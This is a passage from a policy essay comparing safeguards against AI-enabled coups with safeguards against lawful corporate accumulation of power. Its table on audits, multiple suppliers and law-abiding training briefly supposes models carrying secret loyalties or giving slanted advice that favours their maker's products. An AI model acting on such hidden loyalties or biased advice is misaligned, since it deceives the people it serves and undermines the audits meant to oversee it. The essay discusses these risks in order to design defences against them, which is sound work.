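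The better reply is that ordinary politics is tolerable for the losers because they can win next time. If a company's influence makes that much harder, for example by leaving an agency unable to run its own systems, then the influence isn't necessarily acceptable just because it is legal.

Critics have to show this in each case, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Nobody can yet explain why correction would fail in the case of the 2026 midterms, because voters corrected a good deal themselves. For the platforms that connect models to government data, part of that explanation already exists, because an agency that wanted to leave could face years of rebuilding.

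The objection is right that "power grab" should mean a seizure. Using the phrase for lobbying is inaccurate and probably unwise. 80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language partly because talk of power grabs could start a scramble in which people seize power before their opponents can. But the objection gives no reason to stop asking whether anyone can reverse a company's gains in power.

### Which safeguards help with both

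Researchers have proposed many safeguards against AI-enabled coups, and about half of the main ones would also help against lawful accumulation.

| Measure | Against a coup | Against lawful accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of models | Could find a secret loyalty | Could find slanted advice, but would miss lobbying and lock-in |
| Several suppliers | One company's AI can check or stop another's | Makes it easier to leave a supplier, but doesn't help when all of them want the same law |
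| Giving Congress and auditors access to the strongest models | Reduces the plotters' advantage | Lets officials check a company's claims without using its own advisers |
| Disclosure of who uses which AI capabilities | Makes preparations visible | Shows where dependence is growing |
| Whistleblower protection | Makes a plot riskier | Helps only if there is something hidden to report |
| Training AI to obey the law | Makes the AI refuse illegal orders | Very little, since lobbying and sales are legal |
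| Tighter security inside companies | Makes it harder to tamper with a model | Almost none, except against secret changes such as Grok's |

Law-abiding AI is the clearest example of a safeguard that could hinder an overt seizure of power but not lawful accumulation. A model that would refuse to help disable a government's drones would have no reason to refuse to draft a bill that overrides state AI laws, plan its advertising campaign or write to every legislator who might vote for it. Training the model to refuse all political work would be a mistake, because citizens and small campaign groups need that help more than a company with a hundred lobbyists does.

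Audits and multiple suppliers are the most useful measures to start with, but both need adjusting to address gradual accumulation of power. An auditor who looks only for secret loyalties will approve a model that openly recommends its maker's other products. Agencies would also have to ask for tests of commercial and political bias, and the auditor shouldn't depend on the company for future work. Multiple suppliers help only if the agency can move its work between them, so officials should occasionally test this by moving some of it.

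Some safeguards against companies could make a president more dangerous. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. Giving some of that oversight to Congress, the courts and the states would be safer, because a president can't simply order them to ignore abuses.

Guarding against lawful accumulation also requires measures that would do nothing to stop a coup, such as disclosure of who pays for political ads and limits on how long laws that favour the companies last. The June 2026 proposal to override state AI laws for three years had one advantage over a permanent override. The companies would need 60 Senate votes to renew it when it expired, whereas their opponents would need 60 to repeal a permanent one.
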